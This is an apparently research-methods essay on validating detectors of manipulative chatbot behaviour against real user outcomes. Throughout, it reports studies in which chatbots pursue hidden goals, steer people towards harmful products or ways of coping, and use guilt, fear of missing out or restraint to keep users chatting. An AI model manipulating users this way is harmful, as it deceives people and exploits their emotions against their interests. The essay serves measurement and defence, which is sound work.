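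Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Those with moderate or severe potential got a thumbs up more often than average, which fits the evidence that people can like being misled. Users also rated conversations with actualised distortion of beliefs above average, but rated those with actualised distortion of value judgements or actions well below average. These low ratings are weak evidence that users notice some kinds of harm, because the judge identified those last two kinds partly by looking for expressions of regret, which almost guaranteed low ratings.

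An independent criterion must come from outside the text, such as a follow-up questionnaire or a record of what the person bought. Sharma and colleagues recommend interviews with users and randomised trials.

### Simulated users

A cheaper method is to use a language model to simulate users and their reported beliefs or choices. This can produce thousands of outcomes overnight without putting anyone at risk. Those outcomes are a useful criterion only if the simulated users respond as people do, and the evidence so far is discouraging.

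*Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* (Wang and Hu, 2026) used language models to simulate the participants in an earlier experiment, in which people saw the start of an AI's answer and decided whether to rely on it or look the answer up themselves. When the answer concerned college mathematics and sounded confident, people relied on it 90% of the time, while one simulated user, Qwen 7B, did so 5% of the time. The most accurate model missed the human rates by 22.5 percentage points on average. It missed the differences between subjects, such as mathematics and law, by 8.3 points, compared with 4.6 points for assuming that the subject made no difference.

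Some models still put the conditions in roughly the right order. Qwen 72B's rates had a rank correlation of 0.87 with the human ones, although they were off by 31 points on average. A simulation like that might help researchers decide which conditions to test on people first, but they couldn't use it to estimate how many people a tactic would affect. The models in this experiment were small or fairly old, and newer ones may do better.

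These errors are a particular problem for research on manipulation. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) used posts from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their view and publicly mark the replies that succeed. Eight models judged whether each reply would have worked. Their judgments agreed only slightly with the real outcomes (kappas from 0.08 to 0.18), and GPT-5.5, the newest model, did best. The models gave too little weight to emotional appeals, so simulated users could understate the effects of guilt and fear, two of the eight cues in Akbulut and colleagues' list. They also agreed with each other more than with people, which suggests that averaging several models would not remove the error.

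Models do somewhat better at the related task of predicting how a real person will respond. Shen and colleagues gave four models each participant's first rating and the full conversation, and asked them to predict the second rating. The predicted shifts correlated with the real ones at 0.38 to 0.46. But the predictions were off by 14 to 17 points on average, which is close to the error of about 16 points from predicting no change for everyone.

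High accuracy would not be enough either, as Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, explain. What matters is whether the errors are related to the thing under study. If *Z* is 1 for a flagged conversation and 0 for an unflagged one, and *ε* is the simulated outcome minus the real one, then:

bias in the estimated effect of a flag = Cov(*Z*, *ε*) / Var(*Z*)

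Suppose simulated users overstate the belief shift by 3 points in flagged conversations and understate it by 3 points in an equal number of unflagged ones. Their average error is zero, but they create a 6-point difference between the groups that doesn't exist among people. This could easily happen if simulated users react to the same wording that triggers the detector.

False effects are common in other research with simulated participants. Hullman and colleagues describe a comparison of language models with 156 published experiments. The models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects but, depending on the model, also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people.

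Researchers can correct for such errors by measuring the real outcome in a random sample of users and adjusting the simulated results by the difference between the two. Hullman and colleagues call this statistical calibration. When its assumptions hold, it can give more precise estimates than the human sample alone, though the gain depends on how well the simulation matches people and may be small. For a manipulation detector, the human sample would have to cover the same kinds of conversation and the same outcome as the simulation, because a model that imitates shoppers well may still imitate lonely people poorly.

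## Assigning exposure so that effects can be traced to tactics

Once a team has chosen an outcome and found real users to measure it on, it has to decide which users to compare. If it compares people whose conversations contained a manipulative cue with people whose conversations didn't, the two groups may have differed before any cue appeared, because what a user writes affects what the chatbot writes next.

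### How resistance can hide an effect

Suppose a chatbot promotes a risky investment and appeals to fear mainly when people push back. The appeal adds 5 points to each recipient's belief shift. Without it, 100 receptive users would each shift by 20 points, and 100 resistant users would each shift by 5. The chatbot uses the appeal on 20 of the receptive users and 80 of the resistant ones. A detector flags every appeal and nothing else.

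| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| **Receptive users** | 20 people, shift of 25 | 80 people, shift of 20 |
| **Resistant users** | 80 people, shift of 10 | 20 people, shift of 5 |
| **Average shift** | 13 | 17 |

Flagged users shifted 4 points less than unflagged users, so the appeal seems to backfire, although it moved every person who received it 5 points towards the investment. The gap has two parts:

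observed difference = effect of the cue + difference the groups would have shown without the cue

−4 = 5 + (8 − 17)

Without the appeal, the flagged users would have averaged only 8 points, because most of them were resistant.

Fresh and Shin (2026) describe the general problem in *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* A person's traits influence both the outcome and what the person writes, which in turn influences the chatbot's next message. In their example, a therapist and an internet troll each talk to a chatbot instructed to be uncivil. The therapist calms it down and the troll starts a fight, so the two have very different conversations under the same instructions.

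The raw comparison can also overstate a tactic's effect. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* instructed its chatbot to back off when a participant resisted. With such an instruction, 80 of the receptive users and 20 of the resistant ones might have received the fear appeal. Flagged users would then have averaged 22 points and unflagged users 8, so an effect of 5 points would have looked like 14. An analyst who doesn't know how a model responds to resistance can't tell whether the raw comparison is too high or too low.

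It is unclear how much chatbots adapt their tactics to users without being told to. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) simulated 6,000 conversations in which a language model played users with 15 response styles, including argumentative ones. The chatbots used persuasive techniques at about the same rate with every style. This is only mildly reassuring, because most of the techniques were ordinary, such as appeals to logic, and real people may provoke a chatbot in ways that simulated users don't. The mix of techniques did change with the topic. Encouragement appeared in 53% of replies about mental health, compared with 20% overall, so people who bring different problems to a chatbot may receive different tactics.

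If the team had measured resistance beforehand, it could compare users separately within the receptive and resistant groups, and would find the correct 5 points in both. A belief rating taken before the chat captures some of that resistance, but much of it only shows during the conversation. Once a cue has appeared, the user's later objections may be a reaction to it, so adjusting for them could remove part of the effect the team wants to measure.

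A platform that only wants to know which users moved most can still use the raw comparison, which correctly shows that the flagged users moved less. But it would be wrong to conclude from this that the fear appeals were harmless.

### What to randomise

Random assignment solves the problem because a coin toss doesn't depend on how resistant someone is. If half of each group in the example received the appeal by chance, those who got it would average 17.5 points and the others 12.5, which gives the true difference of 5. Researchers can randomise the model's hidden goal, an instruction to use tactics, or the single message that contains the tactic.

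| What researchers randomise | Suitable control group | What the difference shows |
|---|---|---|
| The hidden goal | The same model on the same topic without the goal | The effect of giving the model that goal, however it pursues it |
| An instruction to use tactics | The same model with the same goal but without the instruction | The effect of the instruction, including any side effects on the model's other behaviour |
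| A single message | A message at the same point with the same content but without the tactic | The effect of that wording at that point |

Randomising a chatbot's goal shows whether it can steer people. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had people choose an e-book with a chatbot's help, after secretly marking a random fifth of the books as sponsored. When the chatbot listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally, 26.8% of people chose one. When it was also told to persuade people to pick one, 61.2% did. That instruction changed many things at once, including how long the descriptions were, how warmly the chatbot wrote and what it said about the other books.

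To find out which of these strategies mattered, Salvi and colleagues looked for those associated with more sponsored choices. The two strongest associations were with adding caveats to the other books and describing them perfunctorily. A detector that looks for pressure could easily miss both. But Salvi and colleagues acknowledge that these links may not be causal. The model chose its strategies in response to each conversation, so a shopper who was easy to persuade may also have led it to use more of them.

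Instructing a model to use tactics comes closer to isolating their effects, provided that the models in both groups have the same goal. If one group used a neutral model and the other used a model with a hidden goal and a list of tactics, any difference in effects could come from the goal, the tactics or both. Akbulut and colleagues kept the goal the same when they compared explicit and non-explicit steering.

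Researchers also need to count the tactics in both groups, because a model without the instruction may use them anyway. Poungpeth and colleagues gave their chatbots almost no instructions, and 7,654 of 7,657 replies still contained at least one persuasive technique. If a tactic adds 5 points and appears in 60% of conversations with the instruction and 20% of those without it, the two groups will differ by only 2 points on average. This difference is the intention-to-treat effect, which researchers measure by comparing everyone as assigned, whether or not they encountered the tactic. Dropping the conversations in which the model ignored the instruction would bring back the original problem, because the model may have ignored it when the user was already agreeing.

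Randomising a single message gives the clearest evidence about a tactic, since researchers know exactly what each person received and when. But Fresh and Shin point out that one message combines several features. A guilt appeal may also be longer, more emotional or more likely to end in a question than the control message. Researchers can reduce this problem by writing several versions of each message and matching them on everything except the tactic. The meaning of a fixed message also depends on what came before it. "I understand your concern" can sound sincere after a friendly exchange and sarcastic after a hostile one.

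A study can randomise at many points in a conversation. *Sample Size Calculations for Micro-randomized Trials in mHealth* (2015) describes a design for health apps in which each participant may be randomised hundreds or thousands of times, for example to receive or not receive a suggestion to go for a walk. The outcome is one that can change soon afterwards, such as walking within the next hour. A chatbot study could randomly include or omit a fear appeal at each point where one would make sense, then measure whether the user accepts the next recommendation. This design would be better for measuring quick choices than beliefs, because asking for a belief rating after every message would disrupt the conversation and make people suspicious.

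### Adding tactics to a hidden goal

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, randomised both a hidden goal and a list of tactics. Each of the 233 participants worked through three imaginary decisions, which were either financial, such as choosing a fitness tracker, or emotional, such as handling a conflict with a close friend. Every decision had one good option and three harmful ones. The harmful products included a probable scam and a cheap device with an expensive subscription, and the harmful ways of coping included self-blame and withdrawing from the problem.

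Participants rated all four options from 1 to 10, talked to a chatbot for at least ten turns, and rated the options again. The chatbot was GPT-4o in one of three versions:

- The neutral agent had instructions to help the user without bias.
- The manipulative agent had a hidden goal of steering the user to one harmful option. Its prompt promised 100 points for success, 50 for any other harmful option and none for the good one.
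- The strategy-enhanced agent had the same goal and points, plus a list of 11 tactics such as flattery, false urgency and guilt.

The researchers treated a participant's highest-rated option as their choice. A harmful shift meant moving from the good option to a harmful one, or from one harmful option to another.

| | Neutral | Manipulative | Strategy-enhanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Financial: harmful shift** | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
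| **Financial: beneficial shift** | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| **Emotional: harmful shift** | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| **Emotional: beneficial shift** | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

These figures come from the paper's detailed results. Its abstract gives different figures for harmful financial shifts, without explanation: 35.8% with the neutral agent and 62.3% with the manipulative agent. In both sets, the hidden goal had a large effect and the list of tactics added almost nothing.

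In financial decisions, the average rating after the chat of the harmful option that the agent was promoting was 5.7 with the neutral agent, 7.0 with the manipulative agent and 7.6 with the strategy-enhanced agent. In emotional decisions, the average was higher with the manipulative agent (7.2) than with the strategy-enhanced agent (6.6). Neither difference between the two manipulative agents was statistically significant.

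Tactics may still matter, because the plain manipulative agent probably used some of its own. Its prompt told it to consider the user's vulnerabilities and select a strategy before replying. Sabour and colleagues reported tactic frequencies only for the strategy-enhanced agent, so we can't tell how much the two agents' tactics differed. The strategy-enhanced agent also seldom used some of the tactics on its list. It mostly associated the harmful option with pleasant feelings. False urgency appeared in 3.0% of its financial replies and 0.3% of its emotional ones, so the experiment provides very little evidence about urgency.

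The study was also too small to rule out a moderate effect. A rough calculation from the financial percentages suggests that the list of tactics could have done anything from lowering harmful shifts by about 14 percentage points to raising them by about 11. Each person made three decisions, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

A hidden goal might cause most of its harm through behavior that isn't on any list of tactics, which is a worry for anyone validating a detector. Testing this would require running the same detector on all three agents and comparing its flags with the shifts.

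### One message at the end of a chat

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied what companion apps write when someone says goodbye. They first audited six apps, using GPT-4o to play the user. It exchanged four messages with a companion and then said it was leaving. The researchers collected 1,200 replies, 200 from each app, and labelled the manipulative ones by hand.

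The rates were 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, produced none. The paper's headline figure of 37% excludes Flourish. With Flourish included, the rate across all 1,200 farewells was 31%. The most common tactic was suggesting the user was leaving too soon.

The researchers then ran experiments with more than 3,300 US adults. In one, 1,161 people chatted with a companion named Jessie for 15 minutes. They then saw a pop-up saying that the required time was over and instructing them to say goodbye. Jessie answered with one of six fixed messages, chosen at random, and people could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes. Because the message didn't depend on anything the person had written, resistant users were as likely as receptive ones to get each tactic.

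The table shows what people did after the reply. The last column comes from a separate experiment, in which 1,137 other people each read one of these exchanges and rated, on a scale up to 100, how likely they would be to quit the app. That experiment used a plainer control message.

| Reply to the farewell | Time spent (seconds) | Messages sent | Intent to quit |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Control:** a friendly goodbye | 15.9 | 0.23 | 45.6 |
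| **Fear of missing out:** wants to say "one more thing" | 97.8 | 3.60 | 43.0 |
| **Restraint:** grabs the user's arm and refuses to let go | 63.3 | 1.59 | 73.8 |
| **Pressure to respond:** complains of not getting an answer | 55.1 | 1.46 | 60.2 |
| **Premature exit:** "You're leaving already?" | 43.1 | 0.98 | 47.9 |
| **Emotional neglect:** "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 41.7 | 0.93 | 70.0 |

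All five tactics kept people chatting longer than the control message. The paper's claim of up to 14 times more engagement refers to the number of messages people sent after the fear-of-missing-out reply. The multiple is large partly because people in the control group sent almost no messages. The fear-of-missing-out reply added about three messages and 82 seconds. In another experiment, with 1,160 people, the effect was about the same after a 5-minute chat as after a 15-minute one.

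People rated all five tactics as more manipulative than the control, but only restraint, emotional neglect and pressure to respond significantly raised their intent to quit. The tactic that kept people longest didn't raise that intent at all, so a company that watched only for complaints and cancellations would probably miss it. A detector that gave all five tactics the same flag would hide a threefold difference in their effect on time spent.

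Curiosity and anger seem to explain much of the extra engagement. People who read that Jessie had one more thing to say were more curious than the control group, and their curiosity was associated with staying longer. Anger was associated with sending more messages and words under all five tactics, but not with spending more time, which suggests short bursts of complaint. One person replied, "Sorry that's a little creepy". Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained any of the effect, even though "I need you" is a guilt appeal. A label for the emotion a message appeals to may therefore poorly predict which emotion affects the user's behaviour. The evidence about feelings is weaker than the evidence about the messages because the researchers randomised only the messages. People also rated their feelings after any extra chatting, which may have changed their answers.

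The control message closed the conversation politely, whereas "I want to say one more thing" invites an answer. Some of the difference in their effects may come from that invitation rather than from manipulation. A control that also invites an answer, such as "Is there anything else you'd like to talk about?", would help separate the two.

The extra minute and a half is not harmful in itself and matters little to most people. Many people used it to be polite or to argue, and in a sample of people who kept writing after a manipulative reply, 75% repeated that they were leaving. The farewells were also part of the task, so some participants may not have particularly wanted to leave. A small delay could matter more if it happened every night, but a single session can't show whether it would.

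### What researchers may do to participants

Because researchers can't ethically inflict serious harm, they usually settle for a low-stakes proxy, an outcome that resembles the harm but does participants little harm itself. Sabour and colleagues used imaginary products. Salvi and colleagues used a real choice, but only between a book and a $1 bonus.

Proxies limit what the results can show. The study could overstate the danger, because someone who follows a chatbot's advice about an imaginary fitness tracker might check it carefully before spending real money. It could also understate the danger, because the chatbot had only one short conversation and real manipulation can continue for months. Sabour and colleagues also excluded people with current physical or mental illnesses to protect them, but these may be among the people whom manipulation hurts most.

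Informed consent is difficult to obtain because participants who know that a chatbot will try to manipulate them may behave differently. Researchers therefore describe the procedure but not the chatbot's goal, and ask an ethics committee to approve the deception. Shen and colleagues did this and also excluded extreme or illegal harms, such as instructions for self-harm, from their scenarios. Salvi and colleagues recruited only people who had agreed in advance to take part in studies involving deception. This respects participants' wishes, but people who don't mind being deceived may not respond like everyone else.

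Even mild tactics can upset people. After the farewell experiment, participants discussed Jessie on Reddit, and one wrote that the chatbot was like a former partner who had threatened suicide over a break-up. A consent form that mentions only a chat with an AI companion doesn't prepare participants for that. The form could also warn that the chatbot may write false or upsetting things, without revealing which tactic is under study.

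Debriefing means telling participants afterwards what the researchers hid and why. A good debriefing names the hidden goal and corrects any false or harmful advice. Sabour and colleagues explained which option was best in each scenario and why the others could cause harm. Participants should also have someone to contact if they are distressed, and ideally a chance to withdraw their data.

Researchers can also learn from what people do after a debriefing. In the book study, people first chose whether to keep their book or take $1, and chose again after learning which books the chatbot had promoted. The share who kept the book fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups that the chatbot had tried to persuade, and by 1 point among people who had used an ordinary search page. A few participants apparently no longer wanted the book the chatbot had persuaded them to choose. Most stuck with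 their decision, which could mean that they liked the book or that $1 was too little to make them switch.

Randomising protection is often easier to justify than randomising manipulation. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* gave 488 people the same manipulative chatbot and showed a random half of them warnings that named its tactics and hidden goals. The warnings reduced the average belief shift by 78%. This shows that warnings can help, but it doesn't show which tactic caused the shift, because both groups talked to a chatbot with the same instructions.

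A company whose chatbot already makes guilt appeals could remove them for a randomly chosen half of its users. Nobody would receive more manipulation than before, and the company could compare real cancellations, spending or complaints between the two groups, over several weeks if needed. It would need a good reason to keep the appeals for the other half, and that reason would no longer hold once the company had strong evidence that the appeals were doing harm.

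## Testing whether scores track outcomes

Whichever design a team chooses, the resulting data include a yes-or-no label for each cue in each chatbot message and an outcome for each person. The team has to combine the labels into one score per conversation before comparing them with the outcomes.

### From message labels to a conversation score

Suppose one chatbot sends 5 messages, including one serious threat, and another sends 40, including four mild appeals to guilt. A second judge rates the severity of each cue from 1 to 3.

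| Score | Short conversation | Long conversation |
|---|---|---|
| **Any cue** | 1 | 1 |
| **Count of flagged messages** | 1 | 4 |
| **Rate per message** | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| **Highest severity** | 3 | 1 |

The long conversation looks worse by count and better by rate or severity. A count makes sense if each cue adds to the effect, and a rate makes sense if the harmless messages between cues dilute the effect. Scoring whether any cue appears makes sense if one cue is enough to produce the effect. Akbulut and colleagues used this score when they correlated cues with outcomes.

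The "any cue" score rises with conversation length. If a detector wrongly flags 2% of harmless messages, the chance of at least one false flag in a conversation of *n* messages is 1 − 0.98ⁿ. This chance is 10% for 5 messages, 33% for 20 and 64% for 50. People who talk to a chatbot for longer will therefore seem to have encountered more manipulation, even if the chatbot never used any.

Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, had this problem with classifiers for emotional cues, such as a chatbot calling the user "honey". They checked their results with an adjusted score. For a conversation of *N* messages, of which *m* are flagged, and a standard length of *K* messages:

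adjusted score = 1 − C(*N* − *m*, *K*) / C(*N*, *K*)

C(*N*, *K*) is the number of ways to choose *K* messages from *N*. The score is the chance that *K* messages picked at random from a conversation include at least one flagged message. With *K* = 5, a conversation with one flagged message scores 1 if it has 5 messages and 0.25 if it has 20. Conversations shorter than *K* keep their original score. The adjustment lowered the scores of the heaviest users relative to everyone else's, but the overall pattern stayed similar.

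Teams can also record the probability a judge assigns, not just its yes-or-no label. A judge that gives a guilt appeal a probability of 51% and one that gives it 99% both return "yes". *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) finds that when researchers combine a judge's output with human labels, using probabilities instead of yes-or-no labels can make later estimates more precise.

### Estimating the association

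A correlation runs from −1 to 1. When one of the two variables is a flag, coded 1 or 0, the ordinary (Pearson) correlation is called a point-biserial correlation. It converts directly into a difference between flagged and unflagged users:

difference in average shift = *r* × SD / √(*p*(1 − *p*))

In the experiment by Shen and colleagues, the standard deviation of the belief shift across all users was about 22 points. With that spread, if a detector flags half the users, a correlation of 0.10 means that flagged users shifted 4.4 points more on average than unflagged users. If it flags one in ten, the same correlation means a difference of 7.3 points. A team should therefore report the difference in points as well as the correlation.

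The Spearman correlation uses ranks instead of raw values. It suits severity scales, where the step from 1 to 2 may not equal the step from 2 to 3. It also limits the influence of a few people who shift by 80 points. If half the users are flagged, a Spearman correlation of 0.10 means flagged users rank about 6 percentile points higher on average than unflagged users. A randomly chosen flagged user shifted more than a randomly chosen unflagged one about 56% of the time. If shifts follow a bell curve with an SD of 22, the average difference between the two groups is about 4.5 points.

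Calculating both Pearson and Spearman correlations is worthwhile because they can lead to different conclusions. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* found that people who more often tried to redirect the chatbot, for example by asking for other options, shifted slightly less towards its goal. The Pearson correlation was −0.13 and just reached significance (*p* = 0.047), but the Spearman correlation was −0.07 and was not significant (*p* = 0.298).

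### How measurement error shrinks a correlation

Reliability is the share of the variation in a measure that reflects real differences rather than noise. If the errors in the score and the outcome are random and unrelated, then:

observed *r* = true *r* × √(reliability of the score × reliability of the outcome)

Belief shift is often less reliable than the ratings it comes from. Subtracting one rating from the other removes the person's stable opinion, which the ratings share, but keeps the noise from both. Mohiyeddini (2026), in *Piecewise latent growth modeling as the methodological standard for evaluation research*, gives a general formula. When the two ratings are equally reliable, it simplifies to:

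reliability of the shift = (reliability of a rating − pre-post correlation) / (1 − pre-post correlation)

If each rating has a reliability of 0.9 and the first and second ratings have a correlation of 0.8, the shift between them has a reliability of (0.9 − 0.8) / (1 − 0.8) = 0.5. If the detector's labels also have a reliability of 0.5, a true correlation of 0.30 between the labels and the shift will appear as 0.30 × √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.15.

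Mohiyeddini acknowledges that change scores can be quite reliable when the ratings are good and people really change by different amounts. But *Beyond classical metrics* explains that if a chatbot moves everyone by exactly 10 points, there are no real differences in shift to detect, so reliability can be near zero even with an excellent questionnaire. A detector's scores couldn't correlate with the shift in such a study, even though the chatbot had changed everyone's mind.

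A practical remedy is to ask several questions about each belief and average the answers. In the example above, doubling the number of equally good questions would raise reliability from 0.90 to about 0.95 for each rating and from 0.50 to 0.67 for the shift.

The reliability of the labels is harder to establish. Running the same judge twice isn't enough, because it may repeat its mistakes. Agreement between people roughly indicates how difficult the task is. In Shen and colleagues' study, two trained annotators chose tactic labels for 98 turns and reached a Krippendorff's alpha (which has a scale like kappa's) of 0.47. In a pilot for *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, a language-model classifier barely agreed with human annotators (kappas from 0.01 to 0.11).

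*What Makes a Good Response?* (2026), a study of research interviews, shows how to check whether noisy labels have changed a result. The researchers added extra noise to their judge's scores, in proportion to its unreliability, and saw how much the estimates shrank. They then extended the trend backwards to estimate what they would have found with no noise. Their main conclusion held, although some smaller effects were no longer statistically significant.

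A team that knows both reliabilities can also divide the observed correlation by the square root of their product, which turns 0.15 back into 0.30. But that figure describes a detector whose flags contain no noise. To judge the actual detector, the team should correct only for error in the outcome, which gives 0.15 / √0.5 = 0.21. This removes the noise the study introduced when measuring beliefs and keeps the noise in the flags, which will still be there when someone uses the detector.

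### When errors are not random

The formula above fails if the detector's mistakes are related to the outcome. According to *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), such errors can bias an estimate in any direction and even reverse its sign. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) reports that label errors can bias later results even when more than 90% of the labels are right.

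Suppose a chatbot makes a guilt appeal in 100 of 1,000 conversations, and the appeals have no effect. Users shift by 10 points on average with or without them. The detector flags all 100, but because it also takes the users' messages as input, it wrongly flags 50 other conversations in which the user wrote something like "OK, you've convinced me". Those 50 users shift by 30 points on average.

The detector is 95% accurate, but the users it flagged shifted by an average of 16.7 points and those it didn't flag by 8.8, so a cue that has no effect appears to add about 8 points. Hiding the user's messages from the judge would prevent this error, though the judge might then miss cues that depend on context.

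Another option is statistical calibration, as with simulated users, but with human labels for a random sample of conversations. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) demonstrates two software packages for this, ppi_py and dsl. Errors in the human labels carry over into their corrections, which is a problem when people disagree about manipulation. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* proposes a method that combines at least three imperfect labels and needs no correct ones. Using three similar language models for this would probably be risky, because they may make the same mistakes.

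### How many people a study needs

Power is the chance that a study finds a statistically significant result if the true correlation has a given size. The table shows how many people a study needs for 80% power at the usual 5% significance level. The middle column assumes an SD of 22 and a detector that flags half the users.

| Observed correlation | Difference in average shift | People needed |
|---|---|---|
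| 0.30 | 13.2 points | about 85 |
| 0.15 | 6.6 points | about 350 |
| 0.10 | 4.4 points | about 780 |
| 0.05 | 2.2 points | about 3,140 |

Halving a correlation roughly quadruples the number of people needed to detect it. In the earlier example, measurement error reduced the correlation from 0.30 to 0.15, so a team that ignored this error would recruit 85 people when it needed 350.

A study also needs more people when the detector flags few of them. To detect a difference of 4.4 points, it needs about 780 people if the detector flags half of them, but about 2,200 if it flags one in ten. Studies planned to detect the effect of a whole intervention are usually too small for this. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* reports a minimum sample of 260 people for detecting the effect of its warnings, assuming a difference of 0.35 standard deviations, or nearly 8 points. Its target was 500, to allow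 for exclusions and get a more precise estimate.

A result that isn't significant doesn't show that the correlation is zero, and it may still be compatible with a useful correlation. For example, if a study of 780 people estimates a correlation of 0.03, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.04 to 0.10.

These are numbers of people, not messages. Ten conversations with each of 78 people provide less information than one conversation with each of 780, because some people are consistently easier to persuade than others. An analysis of repeated conversations has to account for this, for example by modeling a separate average shift for each person.

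### What the detector adds to prior belief

To test a detector's incremental validity, a team can compare it with a baseline of prior belief, topic and conversation length.

Prior belief competes strongly with the detector's score as a predictor of belief change, partly because of regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme scores to be less extreme when measured again. Suppose a woman usually rates high-risk investments at about 50, but rates them at 70 on the day of the study because she has just read about a friend's winnings. Her second rating will probably be lower whatever the chatbot says. A rating of 95 can also fall further than it can rise.

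Clifton and Clifton (2019), in *The correlation between baseline score and post-intervention score*, derive how large this pattern should be. If the two ratings are equally spread out and have a correlation of *r* with each other, then:

correlation between prior belief and shift = −√((1 − *r*) / 2)

When *r* is 0.8, the correlation between prior belief and shift is −0.32, so prior belief accounts for 10% of the variation in shift even if the conversation had no effect. When *r* is 0.5, it accounts for 25%. If the two ratings are unrelated, the correlation is −0.71. *Most evidence for the compensation account of cognitive training is unreliable* gives the same value. By comparison, a detector whose scores have a correlation of 0.10 with shift accounts for 1% of the variation.

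Wellbeing scores show the same pattern. In a month-long trial, Phang and colleagues found that people's starting scores for loneliness, socialising, emotional dependence and problematic use were all negatively correlated with how much those scores changed.

In Shen and colleagues' study, predicted and real shifts in belief had correlations of 0.38 to 0.46, but the models had each person's first rating. That rating alone could predict the shifts with a correlation of 0.32 if ratings before and after the conversation correlated at 0.8, or 0.50 if they correlated at 0.5. Shen and colleagues didn't report how well the first rating alone predicted the shifts, so it is unclear how much the conversations contributed to the models' predictions.

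Regression to the mean can also make a useless detector look valid. If a chatbot uses more fear appeals with people who start out sceptical, flagged users will tend to have low first ratings, and low ratings tend to rise. The remedy is analysis of covariance, or ANCOVA, which compares people who started from the same belief:

final belief = *a* + *b* × prior belief + *c* × detector score + topic + length

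The main result is *c*, the difference in final belief associated with a one-unit difference in the detector's score. Clifton and Clifton show that using signed shift (final minus prior belief) as the outcome instead lowers *b*, the coefficient on prior belief, by exactly 1 and leaves *c* unchanged. This equivalence doesn't hold for absolute shift, which needs a curved term for prior belief because someone who starts at 50 can move at most 50 points, while someone who starts at 0 can move 100.

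Unlike *c*, the rise in R² from adding the detector's score depends on whether the outcome is the shift in belief or the final belief, so the team should state which it used. If initial and final beliefs have equal spread and a correlation of 0.8, a score that raises R² by 1 percentage point for the shift raises it by only 0.4 points for the final belief.

The baseline should include topic because people may be easier to persuade on some subjects, and chatbots may use different tactics on those subjects. Conversation length needs more care. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* found almost no relation between length and belief shift (*r* = 0.05), but every participant sent between seven and ten messages, a range too narrow for length to matter much. Length varies far more in ordinary use. A cue may also make a conversation longer, in which case adjusting for length hides part of the cue's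 effect. That is acceptable when testing whether the detector improves a prediction, but not when estimating the cue's effect.

Nor does adjusting for this baseline remove all confounding by user resistance.

### Several cues and several groups

Bonferroni's correction, the simplest for testing many cues, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so with eight cues, each *p*-value must be below 0.625%. Holm's method applies that threshold to the smallest *p*-value, 5% divided by seven to the next, and so on until a test fails. It gives the same protection against false positives and misses fewer real effects. Correction requires a larger sample. Detecting a correlation of 0.10 takes about 1,270 people at the 0.625% threshold, instead of 780 at 5%. Naming one main cue in advance avoids most of this increase.

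Experiments with several groups, or arms, raise a different problem. Suppose 100 people talk to a neutral chatbot, 100 talk to one with a hidden goal, and within each arm, flagged and unflagged users shift by the same amount.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| **Neutral chatbot** | 10 people, shift of 2 | 90 people, shift of 2 |
| **Chatbot with hidden goal** | 60 people, shift of 12 | 40 people, shift of 12 |
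| **Both arms together** | 70 people, shift of 10.6 | 130 people, shift of 5.1 |

In the pooled data, flagged users shifted 5.5 points more than unflagged users. The detector identified the chatbot that shifts users, but it doesn't identify which users of the same chatbot shifted. That may be enough for an auditor choosing which of two chatbots to investigate, but it wouldn't help a company find the affected users of its own chatbot.

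A team should report the relation between flags and outcomes within arms, estimated by adding the arm to the ANCOVA, separately from the relation across arms. The comparison across arms has only one data point per arm. If there are two arms and they differ in both flags and outcomes, the correlation is always 1 or −1, so a study needs many chatbots or prompts before a correlation across them means much.

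### Testing on new people

A team that tries eight cues, four ways of scoring a conversation, and both signed and absolute shift has tested 64 combinations. In a sample of 500 people, the best of them could easily reach a correlation of 0.1 by luck. R² can also rise by chance, because it almost never falls when an analyst adds a predictor to the same data. If the baseline explains 20% of the variation among 200 people, adding eight useless cue rates will raise R² by about 3 percentage points on average.

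The solution is to make these choices on one set of people and test them on another. The split has to be by person, because a model trained on one of someone's conversations may rely on that person's habits when it scores another. Holding out whole topics or chatbots is a harder test, and a better one for a detector that will be used on new topics or chatbots.

When a second sample is too expensive, a team can use cross-validation. The team divides the people into ten groups, fits the model on nine, predicts the tenth, and repeats this until it has predicted every group. If the detector has no value, adding its score to the model will usually make these predictions slightly worse. The result is reliable only if the team repeats every choice, including which cue to use, within each round.

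### A plan to register in advance

The plan below is for an invented study of fear appeals. A team could post it on a public registry before recruiting participants. Its main measure is the partial correlation between the detector's score and final belief, which is their correlation after removing from both what the other predictors explain.

| Item | Commitment |
|---|---|
| **Claim** | Among adults who discuss one of four financial decisions with a chatbot that has a hidden sales goal, a higher rate of fear appeals predicts more movement towards that goal by the end of the chat. |
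| **Detector** | One named model and version, with a fixed prompt. It sees only the chatbot's messages. Nobody has used these conversations to write or adjust the prompt. |
| **Score** | Messages flagged for fear, divided by all the chatbot's messages. |
| **Outcome** | The average of four ratings from 0 to 100, taken before and after the chat. Higher means closer to the chatbot's goal. |
| **Arms** | All chatbots have the sales goal. A random half also have an instruction to use fear appeals. |
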